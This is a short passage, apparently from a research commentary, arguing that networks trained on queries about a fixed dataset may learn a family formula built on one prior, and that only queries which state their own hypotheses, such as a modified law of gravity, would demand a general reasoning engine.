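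Even when the context contains varied evidence, every update starts from the same prior, the posterior that the fixed dataset supports. That requires something like a family formula, perhaps for a very large family, rather than a general engine. Queries would come closer to requiring an engine if they also specified the hypotheses. The 2025 paper allows a question to assume a particular theory, so someone could ask what follows from a set of observations if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. To answer such questions for a huge variety of theories, a network would have to read the theory from its input and reason from it. Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 one specifies how many training queries would be of this kind.
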